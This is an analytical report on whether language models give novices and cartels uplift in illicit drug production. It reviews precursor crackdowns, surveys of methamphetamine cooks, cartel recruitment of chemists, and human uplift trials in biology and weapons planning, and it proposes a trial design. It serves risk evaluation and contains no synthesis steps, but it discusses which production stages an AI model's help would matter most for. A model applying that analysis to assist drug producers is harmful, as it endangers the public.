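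The situation elsewhere is less clear. Precursors may still be scarce for the producers who supply the other regions, or dealers there may have found they can keep selling a weaker product. Users may also have cut down. If the same Mexican producers supply most of the country, a recovery in the West makes a continuing national shortage of precursors less plausible, but that depends on which producers supply which customers.

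### Large suppliers, small groups and novices

These episodes are good evidence that losing precursors can limit large suppliers for months or years. The 1995 closures changed price, purity and hospital admissions by more than small producers alone could account for. The producers still had their skills and equipment but could not maintain output. A large organisation that had lost its precursors would gain much more from help with obtaining them, or with devising a replacement, than from general advice on synthesis.

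The best evidence of how supply cuts affected small groups is the fall in the number of laboratories after the state retail laws. A group that relied on pharmacies had few alternatives, whereas a large organisation could buy in bulk from abroad. This suggests that the same restriction can severely limit one producer and have no effect on another.

None of the studies observes lone novices, and the measures they use could hardly detect them. Suppose a market consumes 20 tonnes of a drug a year and 1,000 novices make 50 grams each. Their combined output would be 50 kilograms, or 0.25 per cent of the total. The national price and purity would look the same if every novice gave up after a crackdown, or if a chatbot helped twice as many to succeed.

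Novices might also fail for reasons that a precursor crackdown cannot reveal, such as a lack of practical skill. The laboratories that disappeared after the retail laws mostly belonged to people who already had that skill. To find out what stops a beginner, researchers would need to observe beginners, including those who have the materials and still fail.

The recoveries show that what limits production can change. Once methamphetamine producers found new sources after 1995, purity and admissions returned to roughly their old levels, and additional precursors may then have been worth less than additional cooks or customers. The value of a language model could change in the same way, since a cook without precursors gets little from better instructions but might get more from them a year later, when supplies have returned. An estimate of uplift made during a shortage could therefore be too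 low for the period after it.

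## Interviews and surveys of drug producers

Cooks can describe who taught them, how many attempts they needed and what went wrong. Price data and seizure forms don't include this information. But few cooks agree to talk. Most of those who have talked made small amounts of methamphetamine, and nearly all had succeeded, or believed they had.

### Who the cooks are

*Patterns of methamphetamine production among an international sample of methamphetamine ‘cooks’* (Puljević, Zahnow and colleagues, 2020) has the most international sample. It uses data from the Global Drug Survey, an anonymous online survey of people who use drugs, and includes everyone who said in 2017 or 2018 that they had made their own methamphetamine. The sample was 125 people in 24 countries, 38 per cent of them in the United States.

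Earlier studies had described cooks as unemployed and poorly educated. In this sample, 51 per cent had at least a high school certificate and 43 per cent had a job, most often as labourers. In their discussion, Puljević and colleagues say most were employed, which doesn't match the 43 per cent figure. Respondents could skip questions, so the share may have been higher among those who answered.

Most of the 125 producers worked on a small scale. The University of Queensland's *Looking through the door of meth labs* (2020) reports that about 47 per cent made the drug only for themselves and 6 per cent made it only to sell. About a third had made it in the past year.

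Puljević and colleagues do not report where these people learned to cook or whether their product was any good. Some of the 125 may not have been cooks. Almost 250,000 people answered the two surveys, so the 125 were about one respondent in 2,000. If one respondent in 5,000 ticked the box by mistake or as a joke, that would account for 50 of them.

For *Patterns of Illicit Methamphetamine Production ("Cooking") and Associated Risks*, Sexton, Carlson and colleagues (2006) interviewed 37 people in rural Arkansas and Kentucky, ten of whom cooked methamphetamine. None reported ties to gangs or organised trafficking. The cooks made the drug mainly to use, give away or barter, with some local sales. Local production had grown partly because people thought it was easy and shared recipes. But the study also found that the people cooking were often inexperienced, high or in a hurry, and that some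 had accidents as a result.

A third group of researchers interviewed 33 people who had cooked meth for a living, in a study announced in Iowa State University's *Graduate student Jacob Erickson is lead author of study on meth cooks* (2019). All were in faith-based transitional housing, and many had limited education, according to a later account from the university. They had held a higher status than other users. This could mean that few users were able to cook, but a cook always has drugs to share, which would probably earn some status even if cooking were easy.

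Differences in recruitment probably explain much of the studies' disagreement about education. An online survey promoted by media outlets will reach more people with jobs and qualifications than recruitment at a rehabilitation facility will. Neither kind of sample represents all cooks, and police files can't settle the question because they mostly lack data on schooling.

### How they learned

The best figures on how methamphetamine cooks learn are old. They come from *Summary Results from the Methamphetamine Lab Cookers Survey June 2001-December 2002* (Valle, Ikegami and Crisp, 2003), the study that Scott and Dedel cite on how often cooks teach others and how few learn from the internet. The police intelligence centre that Valle, Ikegami and Crisp worked for sent 200 anonymous questionnaires to treatment programmes and other services in two Californian counties. Sixty per cent of the cooks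 had learned under the supervision of close friends or relatives, 18 per cent from books and 7 per cent in jail or prison.

The number of cooks in the survey is unclear. Valle and colleagues write that about 31 per cent of those who returned the form were heavy long-term users, and that 41 per cent "from these" identified themselves as cooks. If every form came back, that would be about 25 cooks. But the Los Angeles Times' *Studies Help Police Follow Meth Culture* describes all 200 participants as admitted addicts, in which case 41 per cent would be about 82. Even in a random sample, which this was not, the 60 per cent figure would have a margin of error of 19 percentage points with 25 cooks and 11 with 82.

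The respondents also learned before video sites existed, when far fewer homes had a fast internet connection. A survey of people who began in 2015 might find that many more had learned online. Puljević and colleagues don't report how their respondents learned, so there is no good figure for the years just before chatbots arrived, which matter most for the baseline.

Jason Pine, an anthropologist, spent ten months in Jefferson County, Missouri, and dealt with nearly a hundred people connected to methamphetamine, from cooks and their families to doctors and narcotics agents. In his interview with Robb, *I Embedded with a Community of Meth Users*, Pine calls cooking "a kind of apprenticeship". Cooks pass recipes to each other like secrets or rumours, and beginners learn in the woods or at home, sometimes from parents or grandparents.

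Pine also calls the drug "strikingly easy to make" in Distillations' *Making Sense of Making Meth* (2015). Both descriptions can be true if the apprenticeship is short. Many people in the county repair their own cars and houses, and Pine thinks this familiarity with tools and materials makes tinkering with dangerous chemicals seem reasonable. It might also make them better at it, although Pine did not measure that. A person with no chemistry training may therefore still have relevant skills, and an office worker following the same instructions might do worse.

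The geography of American methamphetamine laboratories also suggests that people learned from each other. Gilbreath (2012), in *From Made in America to Hecho en Sinaloa*, notes that in 2003 police seized more than a thousand laboratories in Missouri and three in all of New England. A White House drug policy official told Congress that year that recipes on the internet were one reason production was growing, but people in both places could read the same websites, so online recipes probably don't explain the regional difference.

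This comparison shows that online recipes were not enough to start production in a new place, but not that a lack of teachers was the reason. New England also had little demand for the drug. Pine attributes part of Jefferson County's high count to police funding and priorities, though policing is unlikely to explain a difference of more than 300 to one.

### What a partner provides

Cooks seldom work alone. In the Californian survey, 22 per cent said they cooked by themselves, while the others had friends, partners, neighbours, relatives or customers with them. *The times have changed, the dope has changed* (Deitzer, Leban and Copes, 2019) reports interviews with 40 women who used a small-scale method that had spread after the retail restrictions. The women cooked as a partner, as the lead or as part of a team, and their autonomy depended on the role. *Qualitative Study of Pathways to Involvement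 and Law Enforcement Avoidance Strategies* (Yingling, 2013) reports interviews with 52 people in Michigan's methamphetamine markets and describes small, loose networks of family and friends, about half of which had some hierarchy.

A beginner in such a network can watch someone do the work and learn what a normal result looks like. An experienced partner can also correct mistakes as they happen, including those the beginner has not noticed and so would not ask about. This is an advantage over sources that only respond to questions. Trials with people could test whether a language model can stand in for a mentor despite this.

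Watching others make methamphetamine does not always teach someone to do it. TRT World's *How narcos brought meth labs to Afghanistan* includes one of the few interviews with somebody who failed. Malek, a man from the Ghoryan district, had watched others cook for years in Iran and Afghanistan. When he tried it himself in both countries, he kept fumbling and nearly started several fires, and he eventually gave up. Local cooks responded to such accidents by organising and supervising teams, so that less depended on each person's skill.

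Partners also trust each other. Social Science Space's *Methamphetamine markets personal relationships and families* (2012) reports that researchers studying American markets were told everywhere that to buy methamphetamine "you have to know someone". Teaching is at least as risky as selling, so a cook has good reason to refuse to teach a stranger. To a beginner, a friend who has visibly made the drug is more credible than an anonymous text.

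Partners can also help with materials. In the survey by Puljević and colleagues, 24 per cent of cooks got their precursors from friends, and Pine describes groups of users who help each other collect what they need. This makes it hard to interpret the finding that most cooks learned from someone they knew, because that person may have mattered mainly as a teacher or mainly as a supplier. A language model that taught perfectly would replace the teaching but not the supply of materials.

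Cooks mention materials as an obstacle less often than one might expect from the precursor studies. In California, 72 per cent said that local limits on buying cold medicines had not deterred them. Up to 28 per cent may therefore have been deterred, which is not far from the 36 per cent fall in laboratories that Dobkin and colleagues later estimated for the state laws. However, the two figures concern different restrictions, and the survey may not have counted cooks whom the limits had stopped for good some years earlier.

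### What large organisations pay for

Fentanyl production in Mexico seems to have begun with little expertise. In The New York Times' *Mexican cartels lure chemistry students to make fentanyl* (2024), a recruiter for the Sinaloa cartel said that about a decade earlier the group had relied on uneducated cooks from the countryside. *Deadly recipe* (Del Muro and Vizcarra, 2025) describes Iván, a 29-year-old with a basic knowledge of chemistry who cooked in Culiacán for two years from handwritten notes and died in April 2023. His employers had spent nothing on his safety because they would replace him if he died, so they do not seem to have been short of cooks.

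The cartel has since looked for people with more training. The New York Times interviewed seven cooks, three chemistry students, two senior operatives and the recruiter. One student, aged 19, described being offered $800 up front and $800 a month, twice the average pay of a formally employed chemist in Mexico. The students worked on making the drug stronger and producing precursors that had become harder to import. The recruiter said that they had made the drug stronger, but none had yet made a precursor.

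*Mexico's Sheinbaum denies NYT claims of chemistry students lured into fentanyl production* (Buttermann, 2024) reports that Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, rejected the story as "more like fiction than fact". But documents leaked from Mexico's defence ministry described the cartel's attempts to recruit chemists, according to an InSight Crime article that Soldier of Fortune reposted. The New York Times also cites a leaked Mexican assessment from 2020, possibly from the same leak, so the two reports may not be independent. A chemistry professor and American officials supported the students' accounts. The recruitment is probably real, but nobody has shown how common it is.

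Double pay may partly reflect a shortage of skill, but it also has to compensate for the risk of prison, explosions and violent employers. The gap between what a chemistry student and an untrained cook earn at the same site would be a better measure of scarcity, but The New York Times gives no figure for the untrained cook. The recruiter had found only three suitable students in months of searching, but he rejected people for being lazy or talking too much as well as for lack of ability, so discretion may be as scarce as skill in chemistry. One cartel boss promised a student a house or a car if he helped to produce precursors, which suggests that the organisation values precursor production far more than the student's time.

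Secrecy can also raise cooks' pay. A local leader in Ghoryan told TRT World that the first cooks, who had trained in Iran or under Iranians, exaggerated the difficulty of the process so they could charge more. Residents eventually realised this and tried it at home. The leader estimated that the trade grew from 30 or 40 households to 80 per cent of the district, although most did only part of the work. Cooks who could run a whole team kept their bargaining power and began to demand a share of the profits. A UN official told Taipei Times (2023) that Afghan methamphetamine was appealing because "you just need the cooks and the know-how."

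In Europe, established producers have paid for foreign expertise. NL Times' *Mexican cartels helping Dutch ecstasy producers switch to meth* (2020) quotes a Dutch police chief as saying that ecstasy producers who wanted to switch to methamphetamine already had the equipment, materials and distribution, and that "only the Mexicans' recipes were missing". EUDA's *EU Drug Market* notes that the knowledge needed for the two drugs overlaps considerably, so these producers were not beginners.

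Mexican cooks travelled to Europe to work in drug laboratories, which suggests that producers there needed more than a written recipe, since they could have bought one. Forbidden Stories' *Breaking Bad in Europe* counted 19 Mexican suspects in Dutch and Belgian laboratories in less than a year, and intercepted messages led police to think there had been many more. Europol and DEA's *Complexities and conveniences in the international drug trade* attributes the cooks' value to "unique knowledge" that lets them make larger and more profitable crystals.

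Cooks' visits to Dutch producers are some of the best evidence that tacit skill matters to large organisations, but there is another possible explanation. A group that sells its expertise has a good reason to send a cook and keep the recipe, because a buyer who has the recipe need not pay again. If the Dutch producers kept making an equally good product after the visitors left, whatever they had lacked could be passed on fairly quickly. Defendants have good reason to play down what they know (one man whom police linked to a laboratory told a hearing that he was a personal trainer), so court testimony is unlikely to help much.

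### Little schooling or good teachers

Many cooks have little schooling, but most of the Californian cooks learned from people they knew, which suggests that skill is a barrier and that social ties help people overcome it. If so, a language model that taught as well as a friend could make a large difference to people who have no such friend. If skill were not a barrier, a model would add little for anyone who could already find a recipe and the materials.

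Neither conclusion follows from the usual evidence for it. Schooling is a poor measure of tacit skill, since a mechanic can be very good with little schooling. People also often learn from friends what they could have learned alone. Most people learn card games this way, although the printed rules are easy to follow.

The barrier to making drugs seems to depend on the drug and the process, and it looks low for small batches of methamphetamine. In Valle and colleagues' survey of Californian cooks, about 52 per cent said their first attempt had worked, though most probably had someone supervising them. The survey doesn't give separate figures for cooks who learned from books, which would have been its most useful comparison.

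People like Iván also seem able to make fentanyl from ready-made precursors. Making the precursors is much harder, and chemistry students funded by a cartel had not managed it. Making methamphetamine for export is somewhere in between, since experienced European producers could make other stimulants but still hired help for it. The skill needed can also vary between stages of making a single drug. In Afghanistan, low-skilled workers do an early stage and more skilled cooks finish the job, according to EMCDDA's *Methamphetamine from Afghanistan*.

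How much skill limits production depends on the task, so a finding about one task is weak evidence about another. A model that could explain the easiest tasks would mostly repeat what untrained cooks already learn from each other. The students face problems that nobody around them knows how to solve, which one of them described as "starting from a blank page". A model that could help with those problems would matter to a large organisation even if it did nothing for a novice.

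### People who tried and gave up

Nearly all these studies interviewed people who had become cooks, so they suffer from survivorship bias, the error of judging everyone who tried by those who succeeded. The Californian answers about first attempts show how serious this bias can be. Besides the 52 per cent who needed one attempt, 22 per cent needed two, 13 per cent three and 13 per cent four or more.

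Let *p* be the chance that an attempt works, and *q* the chance that a person gives up after a failure. The chance of failing and trying again is *r* = (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*). Among people who eventually succeed, a share 1 − *r* do so on the first attempt, and each later attempt accounts for *r* times as many successes as the one before. If *r* is 0.5, the shares should be 50 per cent on the first attempt, 25 on the second, 12.5 on the third and 12.5 on all later attempts combined, which is very close to what the cooks reported.

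But many combinations of *p* and *q* give the same *r*. If nobody gives up, half of all attempts work and everyone eventually succeeds. If 40 per cent give up after each failure, only about 17 per cent of attempts work, and two thirds of the people who try never succeed. The cooks would give the same answers in both cases, so the survey can't show whether a novice's baseline chance of eventually succeeding is near certainty or one in three.

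The finding about teachers has the same weakness. Suppose that 60 per cent of successful cooks had a teacher. If half of all beginners had one, then beginners with a teacher succeeded 1.5 times as often as those without. If only a fifth had one, they succeeded six times as often. If four fifths had one, they succeeded less often than those without. Researchers would need to know what share of all beginners, including those who failed, had a teacher to tell which of these is true.

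Some of the reported successes may not have been successes either. *Cold Cook Methods* (2009) describes interviews with 98 current and former methamphetamine users in the suburbs of a large American city. Some described a simple production method that officials insisted did not make methamphetamine. Users said the product had the same effect, and small producers sold it as methamphetamine. Without laboratory tests of what people made, a survey can count someone who wrongly believes they made the drug as a successful producer.

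Treatment programmes would be a good place to collect the missing data on people who tried to cook and gave up, because they see many users who never became cooks. Valle and colleagues sent their questionnaires to users in general, but did not report how many had tried to cook and given up. A new survey could ask every user whether they had ever tried, what they had to work from, who helped them and why they stopped. If it also asked people who first tried after 2022 whether they had consulted a chatbot, researchers could compare how often people with and without one gave up. However, those who chose to use a chatbot might differ in other ways, such as having nobody else to ask.

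## Controlled trials of people working with language models

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to use either the internet alone or the internet plus a language model, and set everyone the same task. People who don't know which group a volunteer was in then score the work. With enough volunteers, the groups should be alike in everything except access to the model, so a clear difference between their scores measures uplift on that task.

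No published trial appears to have tested illicit drug synthesis. The closest evidence comes from trials of chemical-weapons planning and trials in biology laboratories. The planning trials involve chemistry, but nobody carries out the plans, so applying the results to drug synthesis means assuming that a better plan leads to a better batch. In the laboratory trials, beginners do practical work, but they grow cells and handle DNA. Applying those results means assuming that models help about as much with practical chemistry as with practical biology.

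### Plans that nobody carries out

The largest trial is the July 2026 study by Gupta and colleagues, which Amazon ran with weapons specialists at Nemesys Insights. Its 527 non-expert participants wrote plans for fictional attackers in one of four domains: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. The 137 people in the chemical domain generally had taken at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject, but had no degree in it.

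These 137 people formed three groups. The first group (47 people) planned for six hours with a search engine. The second (45 people) planned for six hours with the model. The third (45 people) planned without the model on the first day, then came back for four hours to revise their plans with it. To measure uplift in planning from scratch, the researchers compared the second group's plans with the first-day plans of the other two groups. To measure uplift in revising, they compared the third group's plans before and after revision.

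Nobody got four extra hours with only a search engine, so the revision measure counts all improvement during those hours as uplift from the model. Most plans would probably improve with another four hours of work anyway. This flaw tends to exaggerate uplift, so it can't explain why the study found no material uplift in chemistry.

A gain counted as material only if it was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, after a correction for the number of comparisons, and covered at least 10 per cent of the scale, such as ten percentage points on an estimated chance of success. It had to meet both conditions both for planning from scratch and for revising. Together, the conditions exclude large differences that could easily be luck and trivial ones that are significant only because the sample is large. In at least one domain, the two comparisons produced significant changes in opposite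 directions, so a study that used only one of them might have reached a different conclusion.

In chemistry, the model did not measurably improve the technical quality of the plans. The non-scientific parts improved when people revised them with the model, but not enough to pass.

A test like this could miss uplift that matters for drugs. If a model raised a lone novice's chance of success from 3 to 10 per cent (invented numbers), it would more than triple that chance, but the gain of seven percentage points would fail the size condition. The rule makes more sense for deciding whether a model crosses a danger threshold than for estimating how much it adds.

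Experts also rated 69 per cent of the model-assisted chemical plans as expert-level or better for instruction. This rating measures the quality of the help, and the study reports no equivalent for people who had only a search engine. The participants may hardly have needed the help, or they may have failed to use good instructions to improve their plans.

Scores for plans that were never carried out are weak evidence. The graders did not know which plans involved the model, which protects against bias, but they were still predicting what would happen. When they graded a later stage, they had to assume that all the earlier ones had succeeded. They were also told not to penalise brief notes if the writer could probably have supplied the detail. These rules are sensible for comparing plans written in a hurry, but a novice at the bench may fail at an early stage or may not know the missing detail.

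The graders' disagreement shows how uncertain such predictions are. Technical specialists gave model-assisted chemical plans an average 11 per cent chance of achieving delivery, while specialists in how attackers operate gave them 23 per cent. For biological plans, the figures were 7 and 25 per cent. Researchers could not settle the question by letting people try the plans, because the task was harmful.

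### Eight weeks at the bench

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, and gave them a fully equipped biology laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Coordinators mixed the samples from both groups before the scorers saw them.

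Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6 per cent). The true effect remains very uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40 per cent with models and 19 per cent without. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

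The results for single tasks are more informative. In cell growing, 69 per cent of the model group succeeded, against 55 per cent of the internet group, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was just short of statistical significance overall, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 procedural steps tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

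That is the best available estimate of uplift in laboratory work, but the researchers chose the pooled analysis after the main one proved too weak, and the interval includes the possibility of no effect. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, expresses "some confidence there was not a large effect". This is fair if "large" means a tripling. But if the baseline is 6.6 per cent, an effect at the top of the interval would raise it to about 17 per cent, which many regulators would probably consider large.

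The internet group's results are just as relevant to drug synthesis. More than half of the group learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to be hard without a mentor because it depends on clean technique and on recognising healthy cells by eye. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. People therefore seem able to learn some tacit skills from video, although most of the Californian cooks in the earlier survey had learned from someone they knew. Videos of a complete illicit synthesis are presumably much rarer than videos of cell growing, so a novice cook might get less help from existing sources than these volunteers did.

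The smaller laboratory study, by Romero-Severson and colleagues, found a difference in the same direction, but it is weak evidence. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with laboratory experience, spent about three days trying to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur about 26 per cent of the time.

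The paper gives inconsistent figures for the second attempt. It reports that three of the five people in the internet group had succeeded after two attempts, but also that only one more person succeeded on the second, which would make the total two. Staff also advised participants who got stuck, so the results don't show what either group could have done without that help. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the study as a pilot and recommend using such work to observe how people use a model, not to test for significance.

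### Why gains on a computer can vanish in the laboratory

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gain in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a trial done entirely on computers. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with the internet alone.

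The figure is an odds ratio, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, and is larger than the ratio of the two success rates. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, a ratio of roughly three and a half. The trial also had fewer independent participants than it might seem, because the same ten people worked on six of the eight sets of problems, alternating between working with and without models. Still, the gain is large and appears on seven of the eight sets.

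On the remaining set, the internet group scored 58 per cent and the model group 53 per cent, which is not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the main scientific paper on the subject, and suggest that this removed the need to search for it. This explanation is uncertain because some models refused to help and the participants' instructions accidentally left out a section. If the explanation is right, models may add much less for drugs whose workable texts are easy to find than for drugs whose texts are obscure or contradictory.

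Models alone often score higher than people using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49 per cent alone, while novices with models scored 25 per cent and experts with the internet scored 33 per cent. The novices had access to better answers than they submitted, so a test of the model alone would have overstated how much these users got from it, even on a computer-based task.

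There are more ways to lose the benefit of a language model in laboratory work than on a written test. A participant answering a written question can copy out the model's reply. A participant in a laboratory has to carry out the reply, notice if something looks wrong and describe the problem well enough to get useful advice. Experts write most test questions and include the relevant details, while a novice may leave out the one detail that matters because it didn't seem important.

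Hong and colleagues found that models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Participants with models sent in their first request for materials sooner than those without, but their requests were correct about as often.

People are also poor judges of whether a model is helping them. Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Drug users who say in a survey that a chatbot taught them to make drugs, or that it was useless, could therefore be wrong.

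*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. But it also describes two studies of written planning that found no significant gains: an OpenAI trial with 100 people, in which GPT-4 brought at most a mild improvement, and a RAND exercise that compared attack plans made with and without a model. Both used models from 2023, which were far weaker than today's.

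Tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) seem more worrying. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that models made non-experts almost five times more likely to write feasible procedures for a hard virology task than the internet alone did. AISI tested this in a real laboratory. The article also quotes AISI's finding that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model, but it gives no success rate for novices without one. The first finding is compatible with the small effect at the bench, because writing a feasible procedure is only one part of completing the work. The second could mean that models help novices, or that most novices would succeed without a model, as they did when growing cells.

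### How training, model choice and time limits change the result

Two teams could test the same model on the same kind of task and get quite different estimates of uplift. *STREAM (ChemBio)* includes preliminary guidance on human trials, based on interviews with people who have run them. The guidance is a useful list of choices that can change the result, though the first version of the standard does not cover everything a trial should report.

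The interviewees said that results depend heavily on how well participants use AI tools, and that some users don't realise they can upload photographs of their work. Training could help, but teaching only the model group could inflate the measured uplift, because the lessons might also convey something about the task. Hong and colleagues avoided this by giving all 153 participants the same four-hour course before assigning them to groups. Even after the course, 40 per cent of the model group never uploaded an image.

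Better training might therefore have produced more uplift, although people who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. But participants chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling probably asked more questions, which could hide a real benefit.

The measured effect also depends on which models participants can use. With several models, a participant can check one against another, which may improve performance, according to the guidance. Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues both offered several. Gupta and colleagues offered one, which makes sense for a company deciding whether to release it. A drug producer can use any available model, so the trials with several models come closer to measuring what language models add as a class. Safeguards can also lower the measured effect if a model refuses to answer. Hong and colleagues used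 models without the usual safety filters, so filtering is unlikely to explain the small effect they found.

A trial's time limit can bias its estimate of uplift in either direction. A short trial will overstate the eventual uplift if the model mainly speeds up people who would have learned the task anyway, because it counts the slower learners as failures. It will understate the uplift if people need weeks to learn to use the model well. In the computer-based trial, the model group's scores improved over time on most of the problem sets while the internet group's barely changed, so an earlier deadline would often have shown a smaller gap. Hong and colleagues allowed 156 hours in the laboratory, which is long for a trial but short compared with the experience of a cook who makes several batches a month for years.

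Real offenders' motivation is harder to imitate. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends pay that reflects skill and bonuses for reaching milestones, because offenders may be highly persistent. Most people who answered Zhang and colleagues' written questions earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers. Someone who expects to sell the product would probably work harder, which would raise success in both groups, but the effect on the difference between them is unclear.

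In the laboratory trial, unauthorised chatbot use by the internet-only group made little difference. Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots on the study's devices, and only four of the 76 people in that group reported occasionally using AI tools for the study. Excluding those four did not change the conclusions.

### The age of the models

All the trials with known models used ones that are now old:

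| Trial | People | Work | Time allowed | Newest models | Age in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | Laboratory biology | About 3 days per attempt, 2 attempts | o1 | About 2 years |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Biology on a computer | Up to 13 hours per task | Claude Opus 4 | About 18 months |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Laboratory biology | 156 hours over 8 weeks | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | About 16 months |
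| Gupta and colleagues | 527 | Written attack plans | 6 hours, plus 4 for revision | Undisclosed pre-release model | Unknown |

The ages in the table are for the newest models, but most participants relied largely on earlier ones. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available only in the last few weeks of the laboratory trial, and only 11 per cent of Zhang and colleagues' participants used Claude Opus 4.

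The safety reports that companies publish with many new models contain little controlled evidence about chemistry. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed a human trial for only one, Anthropic. That trial was about planning how to acquire a biological weapon, and had eight to ten people per group.

Anthropic has run more trials since then. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a report on the model's abilities and risks) lists two uplift trials, both in biology. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released around September 2026, Anthropic relied on expert judgement to assess the model's help with chemistry. Two chemistry experts rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. A third gave it zero, meaning no useful information beyond textbooks or a simple web search. The experts disagreed so widely that an average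 of their scores would mean little. They were also rating the help they received, with no comparison group to show what they would have achieved without it.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) likewise describes a human trial in biology, which found no gain over a comparable open model, and a multiple-choice knowledge test in chemistry. The report acknowledges that a higher score on the knowledge test does not by itself demonstrate an operational capability. The biology trial compared one model with another, not with the internet alone, so it can't show what language models as a class have added.

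OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) places the model family in the company's High category for "Biological and Chemical risk". Because the rating covers both fields together, it doesn't show how much of the concern is about chemistry. It is also a decision about precautions and can't be converted into a success rate for novices.

Trials are slow compared with the release of new models. AISI calls human uplift studies the gold standard for measuring how helpful a model is, but says they are time-consuming and expensive. METR (2026), an evaluation group whose researcher helped run the laboratory trial, reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and that four new frontier models came out while it was under way. METR proposes running large trials about every six months to check whether cheaper tests are still informative. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is fairly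 easy.

Uplift at the bench has very likely grown since mid-2025. Newer models know more and presumably make fewer of the mistakes that held back the DNA assembly task. But some of the obstacles lie with the user. Anthropic's testers found that Mythos 5.1 still made tenfold scaling errors and gave yield figures that proved to be guesses. People who knew how to challenge its advice tended to catch such errors, while others carried them forward, as a novice cook usually would.

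### The missing trial

A trial of drug synthesis would be illegal and dangerous, but a harmless and legal synthesis could serve as a stand-in. *We Need a Baseline for LLM-Aided Experiments*, a post on an online forum, proposes a similar trial in which people with little or no training would get some equipment, a budget, a language model and a harmless task, such as making a common painkiller. The experimenters would vary the model and the difficulty of the task and measure success. The author doubts that a university would allow it, since the participants would be untrained.

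Safety should decide which task a trial uses. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that no probable mistake in a trial should produce anything hazardous, which rules out many syntheses that only skilled chemists can do safely. They also suggest making a task harder with limited time, incomplete supplies or mislabelled samples. Mislabelled samples would be reckless in a chemistry laboratory, so limited time is the better choice. A chemist would still have to supervise and step in before an accident. Since the chemist's warning would also help the participant, the researchers should count that attempt as a failure.

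The task would also have to be about as difficult as the kind of drug synthesis it represents. Experienced chemists could compare the two on the number of stages, the margin for error and the difficulty of purifying the product, and publish only the overall rating. The trial should include both an easy task and a hard one, because the interviews with cooks suggest that small batches of some drugs need little skill, while chemistry students have failed to make precursors.

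A trial comparing a language model with a human mentor would need at least three groups: one with the internet alone, one with the internet and a current language model, and one with the internet and an experienced person at the bench. No published trial seems to include the third group, although many real cooks had such a person. If the groups' success rates are *I*, *M* and *H* respectively, the model provides (*M* − *I*) / (*H* − *I*) of the benefit of a mentor. With rates of 20, 30 and 60 per cent (invented numbers), that would be a quarter. If *H* were barely higher than *I*, lack of skill would not be limiting success much on that task, and the fraction would be meaningless.

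A fourth group could have a mentor who communicates only by text. If people with a model did as well as this group but much worse than people with a mentor beside them, the main limit would be the text format, not the model's knowledge. More capable models would then add little until they could watch the work and comment on it. The trial should use several mentors, because with only one, the results might mostly reflect that person's teaching skill.

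Task difficulty also affects a trial's statistical power. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a task that almost nobody in the internet group can complete. But when hardly anyone succeeds in either group, as in the laboratory trial with 153 people, the trial can't distinguish a useful model from a useless one. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the success rate, researchers would need about 430 people per group if the rate rose from 5 to 10 per cent, but only about 80 if it rose from 20 to 40 per cent. They could pilot the task without language models and adjust it until about a fifth of novices succeed.

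The participants should not all be students. Researchers could recruit people with practical jobs, as many of the cooks in the interviews had, and compare their uplift with the students'. They could also test people who have already made a few successful batches, because a model may add much less for someone who has the basic skill.

Each participant should make several batches, and instruments should measure the amount and purity of the product. *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) is a useful precedent. The study compared recipes by a human and by a language model by carrying them out from the written descriptions alone and using X-rays to identify the products. For one known material, the human's recipe worked and the model's did not. The study involved no novices, but its scoring did not depend on anyone's opinion of the recipes.

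By repeating batches, researchers could measure most of what is missing from the records of real producers, including what share of attempts work, how close the successful ones come to the theoretical yield, and how quickly both improve with practice. They could also record who wants to give up after a failure, which the interviews with successful cooks could not reveal. The figures for giving up would be the least reliable, because paid volunteers have different reasons to continue than people who risk prison.

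Even with a harmless task, the internet would offer more help than it does for an illicit one, because legal syntheses have textbooks, videos and forums that answer questions. The internet group would therefore be better informed than a real novice cook, and the measured uplift would be too small. Researchers could reduce this problem by limiting both groups to a fixed library of texts of mixed quality, after a chemist had removed anything unsafe. A harmless task could also make the measured uplift too large, because a model will help freely with a legal task but may refuse an illegal one. Because the organisers would supply the chemicals, the result would apply only to people who can already get their own.

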